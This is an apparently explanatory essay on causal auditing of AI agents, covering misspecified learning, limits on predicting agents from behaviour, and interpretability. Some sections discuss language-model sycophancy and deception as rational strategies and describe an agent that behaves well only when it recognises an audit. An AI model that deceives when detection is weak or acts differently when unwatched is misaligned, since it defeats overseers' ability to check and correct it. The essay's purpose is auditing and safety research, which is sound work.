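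Predicting effects more accurately may not lead to better decisions. In a different block-pushing task, adding paired training to an existing planner changed its success rate by no more than three percentage points.

### Foreseeing side effects

Language-model agents increasingly simulate the results of an action before taking it. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied this in a simulated household and found that much of the benefit comes from restating information the agent already has. An agent that relies on an optimistic simulation may also attempt an action whose preconditions don't hold, with unintended side effects. The paper recommends comparing the agent's simulations with placebos and with the true state of the environment. If a placebo helps as much as a simulation, the agent's success is not evidence that it can predict the results of its actions.

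*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) includes the effects of tool calls when it evaluates language models over several turns. Measuring effects can show that an agent caused damage, but an auditor also needs the agent's forecast to know whether it expected the damage. Madapathi gives the example of a coding agent that updates a database as requested and silently removes a constraint that other services rely on. Before the update, an auditor could ask the agent to list everything that will change. The auditor could then run the update on one of two identical copies of the system, send both copies the same requests, and compare the differences between them with the agent's list.

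## Wrong models that an agent's own experience confirms

A deployed agent goes on acting and observing the results after an auditor's experiment ends, but it may not discover its own causal errors, because its actions determine which data it gathers. The pump agent cannot hear wear, so its choices don't depend on wear, and its data are free of the confounding in the operators' log. But if it never throttles a pump, it never observes what throttling does.

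### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists have studied this problem in people who learn from the results of their own decisions. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where learning can come to rest when every model the learner considers may be wrong:

1. The agent acts.
2. It sees the outcomes of the actions it took.
3. From the models it considers possible, it adopts the one that best fits those outcomes.
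4. Under that model, the action it was already taking is the best one.

At that point the agent has no reason to change either its model or its behaviour. To measure fit, Esponda and Pouzo use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when predicted probabilities match the true ones and grows as they move apart. They weight it by how often the agent takes each action:

misfit = Σ (share of decisions that go to action a) × KL(true outcomes of a, predicted outcomes of a), summing over a.

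An action the agent never takes doesn't count towards a model's fit, so a model can be badly wrong about that action without fitting any worse. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its immediate payoff, its behaviour can only settle at a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where its actions are optimal given its beliefs and it believes only the models that best fit the results of those actions, among those it considers.

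### The pump agent after deployment

Suppose engineers trained the pump agent's view of throttling once, on the operators' log, and let it update only its estimate of the pumps' general condition. Its model then has one adjustable number, the base rate b:

failure rate if left alone = b

failure rate if throttled = 1.5625 × b

The log gives b = 0.16. When the agent takes over and stops throttling, 25% of pumps fail instead of the expected 16%. Because the ratio is fixed, the agent can explain the extra failures only by assuming that the pumps are in worse condition than before. It raises b to 0.25 and predicts that 39% would fail under throttling. The predicted advantage of leaving pumps alone grows from nine percentage points to 14, so the agent never tries anything else.

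The obvious remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse in order to learn about them. It doesn't help this agent:

| What the agent does | Observed rate, left alone | Observed rate, throttled | Fitted rate, left alone | Fitted rate, throttled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every pump alone | 25% | None | 25% | 39% |
| Throttles every pump | None | 17.5% | 11.2% | 17.5% |
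| Tosses a coin for each pump | 25% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 25.3% |

In the bottom row, the agent has all the data it needs, but no value of b can make throttling the safer choice. The best compromise is almost the reverse of what the agent sees. A far-sighted agent with this model wouldn't experiment, because it would expect no result to change its decision.

An agent that tracks each action separately does better. It starts with the logged failure rates, 16% for pumps left alone and 25% for throttled pumps. As it leaves pumps alone, its estimate for that action climbs to 25%, and it becomes indifferent between the two. A little exploration then shows that only 17.5% of throttled pumps fail, and the agent switches. Without exploration, it would have kept leaving pumps alone if 30% of throttled pumps in the log had failed. Esponda and Pouzo call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the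 agent could represent the truth but has no data that would reveal it.

In one of their examples, an error survives repeated trials. A seller sells an average of 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so the low price earns far more. But the seller considers only demand curves that are too flat or start too low. In the unique equilibrium, it charges the high price once in every 36 periods, expecting to sell 6.7 units at that price but selling an average of 2. It never corrects the mistake, because any curve it considers that would fit sales at the high price better would fit sales at the low price worse, and nearly all its data come from the low price.

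A wrong model can also lead to the right choice. In another example, a worker believes the tax rate is constant when it rises with income. If the worker fits a straight line with an intercept to past tax bills, the slope matches the true marginal rate at the worker's current income, and the worker chooses the best level of effort. Without the intercept, the worker learns the average rate, which is lower, and works too much.

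### Sycophancy and deception in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination and deception can be rational choices under a wrong model of the world, and that more training feedback may therefore fail to remove them.

In their account of sycophancy, a model can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Agreement earns approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. An agent that knew both numbers would be honest whenever p_H > p_S. The misspecified agent treats honesty and agreement as opposite ends of one scale. It believes that agreement earns approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, and the best-fitting value is

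θ = (share of agreeing answers) × p_S + (share of honest answers) × (1 − p_H).

The agent agrees when θ is above 0.5, so honesty is the only behaviour that can last if p_H > 0.5 > p_S. This condition is much stricter than p_H > p_S.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Agent that knows both rates | Agent with one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Honest | Either, depending on where it starts |
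| 0.2 | 0.4 | Honest | Switches back and forth |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Agrees | Agrees |

In the second case, an agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that honesty would earn 40%. If a tenth of its answers are honest, θ is still 0.56, and more than a quarter would have to be honest for it to infer that honesty earns more approval. In the third case, an honest agent sees 40% approval, infers that agreement would earn 60%, tries it, gets 20%, and returns to honesty. To cover cycles like this, Xu and colleagues use a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, which includes behaviour that persists without settling down. The same equations apply to hallucination, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement.

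In their account of deception, the agent gets a reward of 100 if it deceives successfully, −100 if it is caught, and 10 whenever it is honest. Deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10)/200 = 0.45. The agent's beliefs about this risk are limited to a certain range. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent deceives however often it gets caught, and if the whole range is above 0.45, it is always honest. If the range includes 0.45 and the true risk is above 0.45, steady honesty is an equilibrium, but the agent can still justify deception while it has no evidence about the risk.

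### What the experiments can distinguish

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, none newer than 2025: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a random satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers tried 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 steps for each. They showed the model its ten most recent exchanges.

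The results broadly matched the theory. Models were reliably honest where p_H was above 0.5 and p_S below it. When both were high, behaviour varied widely and some runs stayed sycophantic. The models switched most often when both were low.

This is good evidence against the hypothesis that the agent knows the true approval rates, but that is a weak alternative. A stronger one is that the agent keeps a separate record for each answer and guesses 50% for any answer missing from its memory. After ten agreements in a row, a ten-exchange memory would hold no record of honesty, so the agent would guess 50% for it. It would then keep agreeing if agreement usually earned approval and try honesty if it didn't. This agent would produce the same boundaries at 0.5 without putting honesty and agreement on one scale.

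Language models are also known to explore too little. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) lists greediness among the common failures of Google's Gemma 2 models in bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes the same problem in language models more widely. A greedy rule can get stuck even without a false theory. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out that a rule that tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best average so far may never choose the best option again.

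Xu and colleagues measured how often the models agreed and how often they switched, which records only their choices. Asking the models for predictions would be a better test. A model that saw more and more approval for agreement, with no new information about honesty, would lower its forecast for honesty if it used one scale and leave it unchanged if it kept separate records.

The deception experiment is less informative because the three kinds of agent got their beliefs from their instructions. The overconfident agent was told that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". It kept deceiving almost every time, even as detection became certain. The pessimistic agent was told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, and it almost never deceived. These results mostly show that the models followed instructions, and the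 pessimistic agent's instructions changed its goal as well as its beliefs. Neither experiment involved training, so it remains open whether training gives language models such restricted beliefs.

The mathematics is sound, and it shows that making honesty more rewarding than sycophancy may not be enough. The claim that misspecification explains the behaviour of real language models needs stronger evidence.

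### Agents with wrong causal graphs

The economist Ran Spiegler studies agents that fit a wrong causal graph to accurate long-run data, a kind of misspecification closer to the subject of a causal audit. His *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016) introduced personal equilibrium, in which an agent's actions produce data that justify those actions when the agent interprets the data through its graph. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes this as a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

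The best-known example is the Dieter's Dilemma, for which Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, gives numbers. A person is healthy half the time, whatever they do. A blood test is abnormal only when they are ill and haven't taken a dietary supplement. The true graph is supplement → blood test ← health, but the person believes supplement → blood test → health. If they take the supplement on a share q of days, its apparent benefit is

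0.5 / (1 + q).

The supplement's apparent benefit shrinks as the person takes it more often, because it hides more illness and makes a normal test weaker evidence of health. If good health is worth 1 and the supplement costs 0.3, the person settles on taking it two-thirds of the time (q = 2/3) and keeps paying for something useless. A pump agent that mistook vibration for the cause of wear could similarly waste money on dampers.

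Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* shows that such an agent's forecasts are right on average for every possible set of data exactly when its causal graph is "perfect", meaning that the graph has no v-structures (two causes of the same variable that are not linked to each other).

His example of an imperfect graph can be adapted to pumps. Half the pumps have both a worn bearing and a leaking seal, and the rest have neither. Either fault turns on a warning light, and a worn bearing makes the pump fail. The agent sees only the light and believes the faults are independent. When the light is on, it considers three possibilities equally likely (a worn bearing, a leaking seal or both). Two of these involve the bearing, so it puts the risk of failure at two thirds, but every pump with the light on fails. Across all pumps, its average forecast is one third,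 while half of them fail.

Others can exploit such a bias. In Spiegler's main application, a central bank can raise output when the public underestimates inflation, and a public with the wrong causal graph may underestimate it consistently.

The dieter's graph is a chain, so it is perfect. At q = 2/3, the dieter forecasts a 60% chance of good health with the supplement and 30% without it. The average forecast of 50% is correct, but both individual forecasts are wrong, and so is the decision. An auditor who checked only average error would miss the mistake, which shows up when each action is checked separately.

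Acting on a wrong belief can also limit the damage. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2023) considers a useless action that looks effective because of a confounder. Only people who observe the confounder can let it affect their choices, but they also control for it and learn that the action is useless. Nobody's choices then vary with the confounder, and the misleading correlation disappears. The result requires that everyone has the same preferences and, roughly, that some people simply observe more than others. If different people observe different variables, the correlation can persist. A company could recreate the problem by pooling data from pump agents with different sensors.

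In all these models, the agent never questions its graph. The dieter could refute their graph by noticing that health doesn't vary with the supplement. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) observes that most papers in this field take the wrong model as given. This assumption is a serious limitation for people but may be realistic for an AI agent, because engineers often decide which parts of a model can change after deployment.

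### Monitoring and exploration

Once the pump agent has adjusted its base rate, it correctly predicts that 25% of pumps will fail. A monitor that compares predictions with events would stop raising alarms after the early one, although the plant would still be losing 7.5 more pumps per hundred than necessary. Checking the predictions for each action separately wouldn't help, because the agent takes only one action.

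An auditor should therefore keep the agent's original forecast, because the rise from 16% to 25% is evidence about how the operators chose pumps. The action is the same and only the way of choosing pumps for it has changed, so the rate should have stayed at 16% if the operators' choices had been unrelated to the pumps' condition. The agent's rival explanation is that the pumps have deteriorated, which the auditor can test by returning some of them to the operators. With half the pumps throttled, the agent would predict that 0.5 × 39% + 0.5 × 25% = 32% will fail. The real figure would be 20.5%, and a trial of about 150 pumps would detect the difference roughly nine times in ten. The test adds little risk because the operators' policy is already familiar.

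Before allowing any exploration, an auditor could check offline whether the agent can learn from it. The auditor would give a copy of the agent invented records in which throttled pumps fail less often than the others, and see whether it ever recommends throttling. The agent with the fixed ratio never would, so engineers would have to change its model before letting it explore.

Exploring on real equipment carries the same risks as a randomised trial, and the agent's own estimates of those risks are unreliable. The pump agent overestimates the risk of throttling, and another agent could just as easily underestimate the risk of a disastrous action. People who know the plant should therefore decide which actions an agent may try, and how often.

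Some false beliefs are also better left uncorrected. In the deception game of Xu and colleagues, an agent may stay honest because it overestimates the chance of getting caught. If detection is weak, the agent would learn through exploration that it benefits from deception.

Xu and colleagues prefer to restrict what an agent can believe, so that it cannot represent a dangerous action as safe. This could work where designers already know which action is dangerous. But the pump agent has this kind of restriction, since it cannot represent throttling as the safer choice, and at this plant the restriction causes the harm.

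## What cannot be learned from an agent's behaviour and data

The pump agent cannot correct its model from experience because its records include no throttled pumps. More varied records would solve that problem, but some causal questions cannot be answered with any number of records of a given kind. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that such questions almost always exist. For similar reasons, there are limits to what an auditor can predict about an agent by watching it.

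### The causal hierarchy theorem

The theorem concerns the three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. For a given system, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every causal model that has the same recorded variables as the true model and agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, we could predict the result of every experiment from correlations alone. Experiments would likewise be enough to answer every question about what would have happened under different circumstances if counterfactuals collapsed to interventions.

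According to the theorem, the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

The proof constructs a rival to the true model, which is always possible for association and intervention. If the true model contains any association, every recorded variable in the rival depends only on a single hidden variable. The rival reproduces all the associations, but in it no recorded variable affects any other.

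If the true model contains no associations, the rival adds an effect that the records don't show. In one of the paper's examples, one coin toss decides whether a patient gets a treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival model, patients get the treatment only when the two tosses match. They recover if the first toss is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose tosses are tails then heads, but they never get it because their tosses don't match. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. But treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to three quarters in the rival model and leave it at one half in the true one.

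In some models, experiments can settle every counterfactual question. This is true when a coin toss sets one variable and a second variable always copies the first. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out that it is also true of any fully deterministic model. For almost all other models, the proof that experiments are not enough takes two background conditions that lead to different responses to the same intervention and swaps those responses with a small probability. The swap leaves the rates in every experiment unchanged but changes the answers to some counterfactual questions, as it did for the plant's insurer.

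Bareinboim and colleagues stress that lower-level data can still often answer a higher-level question when combined with assumptions, such as a partly known causal graph. But the theorem means that the data cannot supply those assumptions.

### Two models of the pump log

Applied to the pump log, the proof's first construction gives a model in which every pump belongs to one of four hidden types:

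| Hidden type | Share of pumps | What the operators do | Result, whatever they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | Throttle | Fails |
| 2 | 37.5% | Throttle | Survives |
| 3 | 8% | Leave alone | Fails |
| 4 | 42% | Leave alone | Survives |

Half of these pumps are throttled. Of those, 25% fail, compared with 16% of the rest. In the agent's unconfounded model, a coin toss decides whether to throttle a pump, and throttling itself raises the failure rate from 16% to 25%. This model gives the same share of pumps for each combination of throttling and failure. The two models assign the same probability to every possible log, so no statistical comparison can favour either one.

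The unconfounded model predicts that failures would rise if the agent throttled every pump, while the confounded model predicts no change. An auditor who preferred models without hidden variables would choose the unconfounded model, which leads to the wrong action at this plant.

The problem remains when the plant is described more coarsely. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for abstract models, which merge detailed variables into broader ones. Even if an abstract model matches every association in the detailed system, it is almost never guaranteed to match the effects of interventions.

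### Predicting a grounded agent

An auditor who watches an agent knows neither the true model of the world nor the agent's model of it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer could predict an agent's decisions in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. This observer may have records from only one environment, whereas the procedures that reconstruct a model from an agent's choices use choices made under many shifts.

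The agent is assumed to act as if it had a structural causal model, which may differ from the true one, and to pick the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and the observer can see it.

They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. Formally, for every decision d, the agent's model and the real environment give the same probabilities for all the listed variables under do(d). The pump agent is not grounded, because it expects 16% of pumps to fail if it leaves them alone, but the real figure is 25%. An agent that had learned from a randomised trial would know both true rates and so be grounded. Bellot and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which tries actions and sees their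 results.

After something in the environment changes, the agent is weakly predictable in a given situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every model the agent could have. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

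The calculation uses the agent's preference gap between two decisions:

preference gap = expected utility of d − expected utility of d*

Both terms come from the agent's own model of the changed environment. If the smallest gap across all the models it could have is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Z is a measure of blood pressure that is either 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. The system predicts the effects of both treatments exactly under normal conditions. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1.

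The table gives outcomes under treatment 0 and then treatment 1. The last two columns come from two models that the system might have.

| Patient type | Normal Z | Normal outcomes | Model A, Z fixed at 1 | Model B, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
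| Share doing well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit all the observations, and under normal conditions treatment 1 is the better choice in both. If Z were fixed at 1, a system with model A would still choose treatment 1, but a system with model B would switch to treatment 0.

The bounds on the preference gap follow from what fixing Z leaves unchanged. Two fifths of patients have Z = 1 already, so the second drug makes no difference to their outcomes. The other three fifths have never been seen with Z = 1, and the system might believe anything about them. For each treatment t,

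lowest share doing well = P(Z = 1 and outcome = 1 under t)

highest share doing well = lowest share + P(Z = 0)

For treatment 1 the range is 0.4 to 1.0, and for treatment 0 it is 0.2 to 0.8. The smallest possible gaps are therefore

treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The bounds are tight, meaning some model reaches each of them (Model B reaches −0.4). With no data, both would be −1, so the observer has learned something from watching the system, but not enough to predict its choice.

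Prediction becomes possible if the new condition was already common. Among patients with Z = 1, all do well under treatment 1 and half do under treatment 0. If those rates stayed the same, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two thirds of patients had Z = 1 to begin with. In general the share must exceed

1 / (1 + difference between the two success rates).

When two actions have similar failure rates, an observer can therefore be sure which one the agent will choose under new conditions only if most cases already meet those conditions. Suppose the pump company plans to fit a new filter to every pump. Its agent knows the true failure rates, 17.5% with throttling and 25% without, and these rates also hold among pumps that already have the filter. An observer could be sure that this agent will go on throttling only if more than 93% of pumps already had the filter.

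Records from several environments narrow the range and never widen it. Suppose the company plans to fit a new filter and a new seal, and half of the pumps already have the filter and half have the seal, independently of each other. Normal records show the results of the full change for only a quarter of the pumps. If the agent has also worked at a plant where every pump had the filter, the records from that plant show those results for half of its pumps.

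Real agents have slightly wrong beliefs even about familiar environments. Bellot and colleagues call an agent approximately grounded if its probabilities are within a set distance of the true ones. In the medical example, they allowed the probability of any event to be off by up to 0.1. They then sampled distributions within that limit and took the smallest gaps they found, which loosened the bounds from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. The exact worst cases are −0.6 and −0.9, since random sampling can miss the extremes. The first bound falls by 0.2 because it depends on two probabilities that can each be off by 0.1. The second falls by 0.1 because one of its two probabilities is already zero and cannot go lower.

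### Changes that nobody has specified

In the medical example, everyone knows that the second drug sets Z to 1. Often people know only that something about a variable will change. Bellot and colleagues proved that if an agent learns that the mechanism behind a variable has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision by the agent. The preference gap can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the records contain.

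Suppose the change gives every patient the opposite value of Z. Nobody has seen how any patient would fare with the opposite value, so the agent could believe that treatment 1 would now fail for everyone and treatment 0 would always work, or the reverse. This change affects every patient, while fixing Z at 1 left two fifths of them unchanged. If the agent doesn't know what kind of change to expect, the observer has to allow for this change.

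Partial information about the new environment may help. Suppose the hospital will treat older patients, raising the share with Z = 1 from 40% to 90%, and both the observer and the system know these figures. For patients with Z = 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least −0.56, while the lower bound for treatment 0 is still −1. The formula for these bounds isn't tight, so the system may be more predictable than the bounds imply.

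All of these are worst cases over every model that fits the records, including far-fetched ones. Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed weighing rival theories by their probability given the data, which would give narrower predictions. But the data can't change the relative probability of two models that fit them equally well. An observer who thought one such model was nine times as likely as the other before watching the system would still think so afterwards.

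### Perceived fairness and harm

An auditor might also want to know what an agent believes about the people its decisions affect. By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues define an agent's counterfactual fairness gap as the difference the agent expects between the results for people in one group and the results those same people would have had in another group.

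An agent's behaviour provides almost no information about this gap. Suppose 60% of patients in the first group do well. The agent may believe that none of the patients in that group would have done well as members of the other group, a gap of −0.6, or that all of them would have, a gap of 0.4. The range of possible gaps always has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour that an agent expects to treat people unfairly, or that it expects to be close to fair.

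A different definition, direct discrimination, looks at the effect of group membership with everything else the agent sees held fixed. Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour does narrow down its possible beliefs about this effect, but often only slightly. Without any data, the range of possible values has a width of 2. Behaviour reduces that width by the share of people in the situation concerned, so for a situation that covers a tenth of the population, it rules out only 5% of the range.

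Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. A decision harms someone, in the sense that Bellot and colleagues use, if they would have been better off under a default decision. When outcomes are simply good or bad, expected harm is the share of cases in which the default would have turned out well and the decision turns out badly. If S₀ is the success rate under the default and S that under the decision, then

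max(0, S₀ − S) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(S₀, 1 − S).

(The formula printed in the paper bounds the share of cases in which both decisions turn out well, which doesn't match its own definition of harm.)

If treatment 1 is the default, the medical system must believe that treatment 0 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. A pump agent that knew both true failure rates would have to believe that between 7.5% and 25% of pumps would fail if left alone but not if throttled. If such an agent still left the pumps alone, its developers could not claim that it was unaware of the harm.

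Harm can be bounded because a grounded agent has the outcome rates for the same population under each decision, and these limit the share of people who could fare worse under one decision than under the other. Fairness cannot be bounded in this way because the agent has outcome rates only for the first group as it is, and nobody has observed those people as members of the other group.

### When the premises fail

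These results are mathematical, and Bellot and colleagues didn't test them on trained agents. The results assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops, although an agent that controls a plant is usually part of such a loop. They also depend on three premises about the agent.

An agent might not maximise expected utility. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that notices a difference between two decisions only if it is larger than some threshold λ. In the filter example, a threshold of 0.05 raises the share of pumps that must already have the filter from 93% to about 98%. With a threshold of 0.075, no share is enough, because the real difference is no larger than that. Developers may also train an agent never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. This also breaks the premise that the agent maximises expected utility, but the agent would be easier to predict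 if it followed the rule reliably.

The observer might be wrong about the agent's goal. Suppose the medical system has learned to pursue its own standard of health instead of the recorded outcome. If at least 90% of patients with a good recorded outcome meet that standard, the bounds on the system's preference gap are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the standard relates to the recorded outcome, both bounds fall to −1. Even if every patient with a good recorded outcome met the standard, the first bound would be −0.6 instead of −0.4, because some patients with a bad recorded outcome might also meet it.

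An agent may also behave differently in an audit than in use. One limitation Bellot and colleagues list is their assumption that a single world model underlies an agent's past and future behaviour. Leading language models now sometimes show signs of recognising that they are being tested.

An agent that recognises a test could still have one consistent model that includes a variable for whether anyone is checking. For example, a pump agent could throttle pumps correctly in a thousand trials with an engineer present and never throttle them on an unsupervised night shift. In their formula, let Z = 1 stand for ordinary use. If every record comes from an audit that the agent recognised, the share of records with Z = 1 is zero. The bounds on each decision's expected utility in ordinary use then run from 0 to 1, and more tests of the same kind would not narrow them.

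Records of ordinary use would narrow the bounds, as long as the agent can't tell which records an auditor will read. Auditors can also try to make tests look exactly like ordinary use, but then they must also infer from the agent's behaviour whether it believes it is being tested.

Extra causal knowledge can make an agent easier to predict. If nothing unrecorded influenced both blood pressure and recovery, the rates among patients with Z = 1 would apply to everyone. An agent that knew there was no such influence would expect success rates of 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, and would choose treatment 1. But knowing that two variables are unconfounded helps an observer predict an agent only if the agent also believes it.

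### Looking inside the agent

An auditor with full access to an agent's network can examine much more than its behaviour. The weights determine every step from input to output, so the network is itself a causal model with known mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows all of a system's mechanisms can compute any causal fact about it. The auditor could give the medical system the inputs it would receive for patients on the second drug and see what it chooses.

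This escapes the limits on prediction, but only for inputs that the auditor thinks of and can reproduce. To anticipate other situations, the auditor needs a description of the agent's reasoning that is short enough for a person to understand. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for such descriptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the version that researchers usually have in mind, in which one divides the network's activations into groups and matches each group to a variable in a simpler causal model. The match has to survive interventions. For a pump agent with a microphone, a test could go as follows:

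1. Propose a simple model, such as: noise affects the agent's estimate of wear, and the wear estimate and throttling together determine the failure rate it predicts.
2. Choose the group of activations that is supposed to represent the wear estimate.
3. Run the network on recordings of a worn pump and a sound one, and copy the chosen activations from the worn pump's run into the other.
4. Check whether the predicted failure rate changes to the one that the simple model gives for a worn pump.

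Beckmann and colleagues similarly replaced the taxi position encoded in a transformer and found that its next turn changed. A probe that only reads wear from the activations provides weaker evidence, because it shows an association inside the network but not how the network uses the information.

A description can pass such tests without being the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on toy tasks for which they could list every candidate explanation. Their main findings, as summarised in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), were that several circuits (subsets of a network's components) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

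Both problems could mislead an auditor at the plant. Suppose two neurons each respond to wear, and the agent throttles if either is active. Either neuron alone is enough to reproduce the agent's choices, so an auditor might find one and conclude that it holds the agent's belief about wear. Switching that neuron off would not change those choices, because the other would still be active.

For the second problem, suppose a group of activations is strong for some pumps and weak for others. It might represent wear, or whether the human operators would have throttled the pump. If the tests use only worn pumps that the operators throttled and sound pumps that they left alone, every swap would fit both interpretations equally well. But wear is a cause of failure, whereas the operators' throttling is only a habit associated with it. To tell the two interpretations apart, the auditor would need recordings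 of worn pumps that the operators left alone.

These findings come from toy networks, which may exaggerate the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested pre-trained language models from three families on questions in ordinary language. For each group of neurons that an explanation would normally report, it tested every possible subset. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is partly reassuring, but an agent is likely to be least sure when two actions look almost equally good, which is also when a small causal error can change its choice.

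Researchers also disagree about what should follow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. It also objects that causal abstraction is an all-or-nothing standard, which can't rank partly correct explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, but they also suggest that researchers could state what practical purpose an explanation should serve.

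The practical approach suits an audit better. Two descriptions of an agent can both be acceptable if they predict the same choices in every situation it might reach. If they disagree about a situation that matters, that situation is a useful test. Resolving such disagreements is easier than dealing with learned variables that don't match the world's, since the auditor can repeat experiments on a network as often as necessary. But even a complete and unique description would show only what the agent believes, not whether those beliefs are right.

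### Variables that nobody has thought of

All of these results start from a list of variables. The hierarchy theorem compares models with the same recorded variables, and grounding requires correct beliefs about the variables on the list. But the list may be incomplete in ways that neither the agent nor the auditor suspects.

Unknown causes are the least serious problem, because the background variables in a structural causal model represent everything that is not on its list of variables. In the medical example, the bounds hold no matter which hidden traits link blood pressure to recovery.

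Unknown outcomes are more dangerous, as with the reactor whose temperature nobody recorded. Suppose throttling never overheats the reactor at one plant but overheats it on 30% of shifts at another. An agent that knows both true failure rates is grounded at both plants, and its behaviour and records are the same at both. An auditor therefore can't calculate an upper limit on the harm to the reactor from those records, and would need to get one from someone who knew what the pump was cooling.

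A change can also have effects that nobody has listed. The bounds for patients on the second drug assume that it fixes Z and changes nothing else. If the drug also stopped the body from absorbing treatment 1, patients who already had Z = 1, on whom the observer's calculation relies, would no longer fare as they did before. Treatment 0 might then be the better choice, even if the observer had ruled it out as the worse one.

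Internal access helps only if the agent has a variable that the auditor lacks. In a test of causal abstraction, the auditor proposes the variables, so the test can reject a proposal but can't produce a new one. The proposal's failures can still provide clues. If the simple model predicts the effect of most swaps but goes wrong for pumps near the river, the agent may be responding to something about those pumps that isn't on the auditor's list, such as silt in the water. If the agent lacks the variable too, examining the network won't reveal it, and the first warning may come from someone outside the audit, such as a reactor operator who reads a gauge that nobody had connected to the log.
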